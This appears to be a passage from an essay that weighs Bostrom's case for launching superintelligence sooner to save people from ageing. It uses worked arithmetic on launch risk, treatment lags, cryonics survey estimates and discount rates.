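Unlike faster AI development, direct spending on ageing research doesn't risk killing everyone. If ordinary research would cure ageing in 40 years, doing so a year sooner would save about 99 million people now alive. The US National Institutes of Health spends less than 1% of its roughly $47 billion budget on the basic biology of ageing, and the metformin trial described earlier still needs tens of millions of dollars. More money might not help much if the problem is mainly that nobody understands ageing. Still, anyone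 who wants faster AI because people are dying should also support funding that trial, since it is much cheaper and can go ahead whatever happens to AI.

### Could the dying wait?

Brain preservation, usually called cryonics, could make delays matter less for the oldest people, who might otherwise die before new treatments reach them. Doctors or technicians would preserve a person's brain with chemicals or cold soon after death, in the hope that later technology could restore the person. Nobody has revived a preserved person or shown that it can be done. The case for trying is that long-term memories probably depend on the physical connections between brain cells, which don't vanish when the heart stops.

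In a survey that advocates of preservation helped run, neuroscientists' median estimate was a 40% chance that a well-preserved brain would keep its long-term memories. Doctors typically gave a 25% chance that such a patient could ever be revived. These guesses assume the procedure is done well, which would be hard in the circumstances in which most people die.

Suppose an 80-year-old arranges to be preserved, and let b be the chance that it works. The danger is 20% today and falls by 10% a year, and treatments, including revival, arrive 20 years after launch. The 80-year-old can compare two dates:

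1. If the launch is today, it goes well with a probability of 80%. The person is then treated if they live 20 years (3%), or if they die first and preservation works (97% × b).
2. If the launch is in 20 years, it goes well with a probability of about 98%. The treatments would arrive when the person would have been 120, so they depend entirely on preservation, and their chance is b.

Waiting is better if 0.98b is greater than 0.8 × (0.03 + 0.97b), which is true if b is above about 13%. So on the doctors' estimate, even a selfish 80-year-old would do better to wait for a safer launch. This result depends on the lag. If treatments arrived on launch day, the 80-year-old could be almost sure of getting one by launching now, and waiting would be better only if preservation had more than about an 81% chance of success.

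Bostrom told a reader that there is a reasonable chance today's cryonics methods preserve people well enough for later revival, and may have done so for decades, but that hardly anybody signs up. Cryonics organisations have preserved only several hundred people, so preservation now makes almost no difference to the 62 million who die each year. To matter for most of them, it would have to become a normal part of hospital care in most countries, which would also take a long time.

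### What defenders of speed can answer

Bostrom also expects life after launch to be better as well as longer, and some of the improvement might come before drug trials are finished. With medicine arriving 20 years after launch and a 3% discount rate, the acceptable danger would be 60% if life became twice as good for everyone on launch day, 46% if that improvement came only with the medicine, and 21% if life didn't improve at all. This is a good reply to the objection about lags, but it means the case for speed no longer rests mainly on deaths from disease, because someone who expects life to become twice as good should accept a 50% danger even without new medicine.

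A lag in benefits can reverse the effect of impatience on the best launch date. Bostrom finds that if life becomes much better at launch, a higher discount rate favors launching sooner, because impatient people don't want to wait for the improvement. For a 50% danger that falls by 10% a year, the best delay shortens from 7.7 years at a 1.5% discount rate to 5.7 years at 5%. If life improves only when a treatment arrives 20 years after launch, the same rise in the discount rate lengthens the best delay from 9.8 years to about 13.

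Superintelligence might quickly protect people from other disasters. Bostrom thinks it could help prevent wars and engineered pandemics, and he notes that a nuclear war would be terrible for people now alive even if humanity eventually recovered. If other causes had a 0.1% chance of killing everyone each year, and superintelligence removed that risk at once, a year's delay would lead to another 8 million deaths on average. To be worthwhile, the delay would then have to cut the danger from AI by about 0.85 percentage points instead of 0.75. The increase is modest, though people who fear a major war in the next decade would put the number much higher. Systems nearly as capable as superintelligence could also make such disasters more likely during the delay.

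The most direct reply is that superintelligence could make the lag shorter than 20 years. If it designed a treatment so effective that a trial could show the benefit within a few months, and regulators offered it to the very old first, an 80-year-old might wait only two years. At a 3% discount rate, that person should accept a 75% danger, nearly as much as with no lag. For the average person, cutting the lag from 20 years to five raises the acceptable danger from 21% to about 38%. That would restore much of the original argument, but only if the treatment were a pill or something else that factories could make by the billion and governments wanted to share. A poor 60-year-old would still gain little if a cure took a decade to reach the local clinic, however quickly it was invented.
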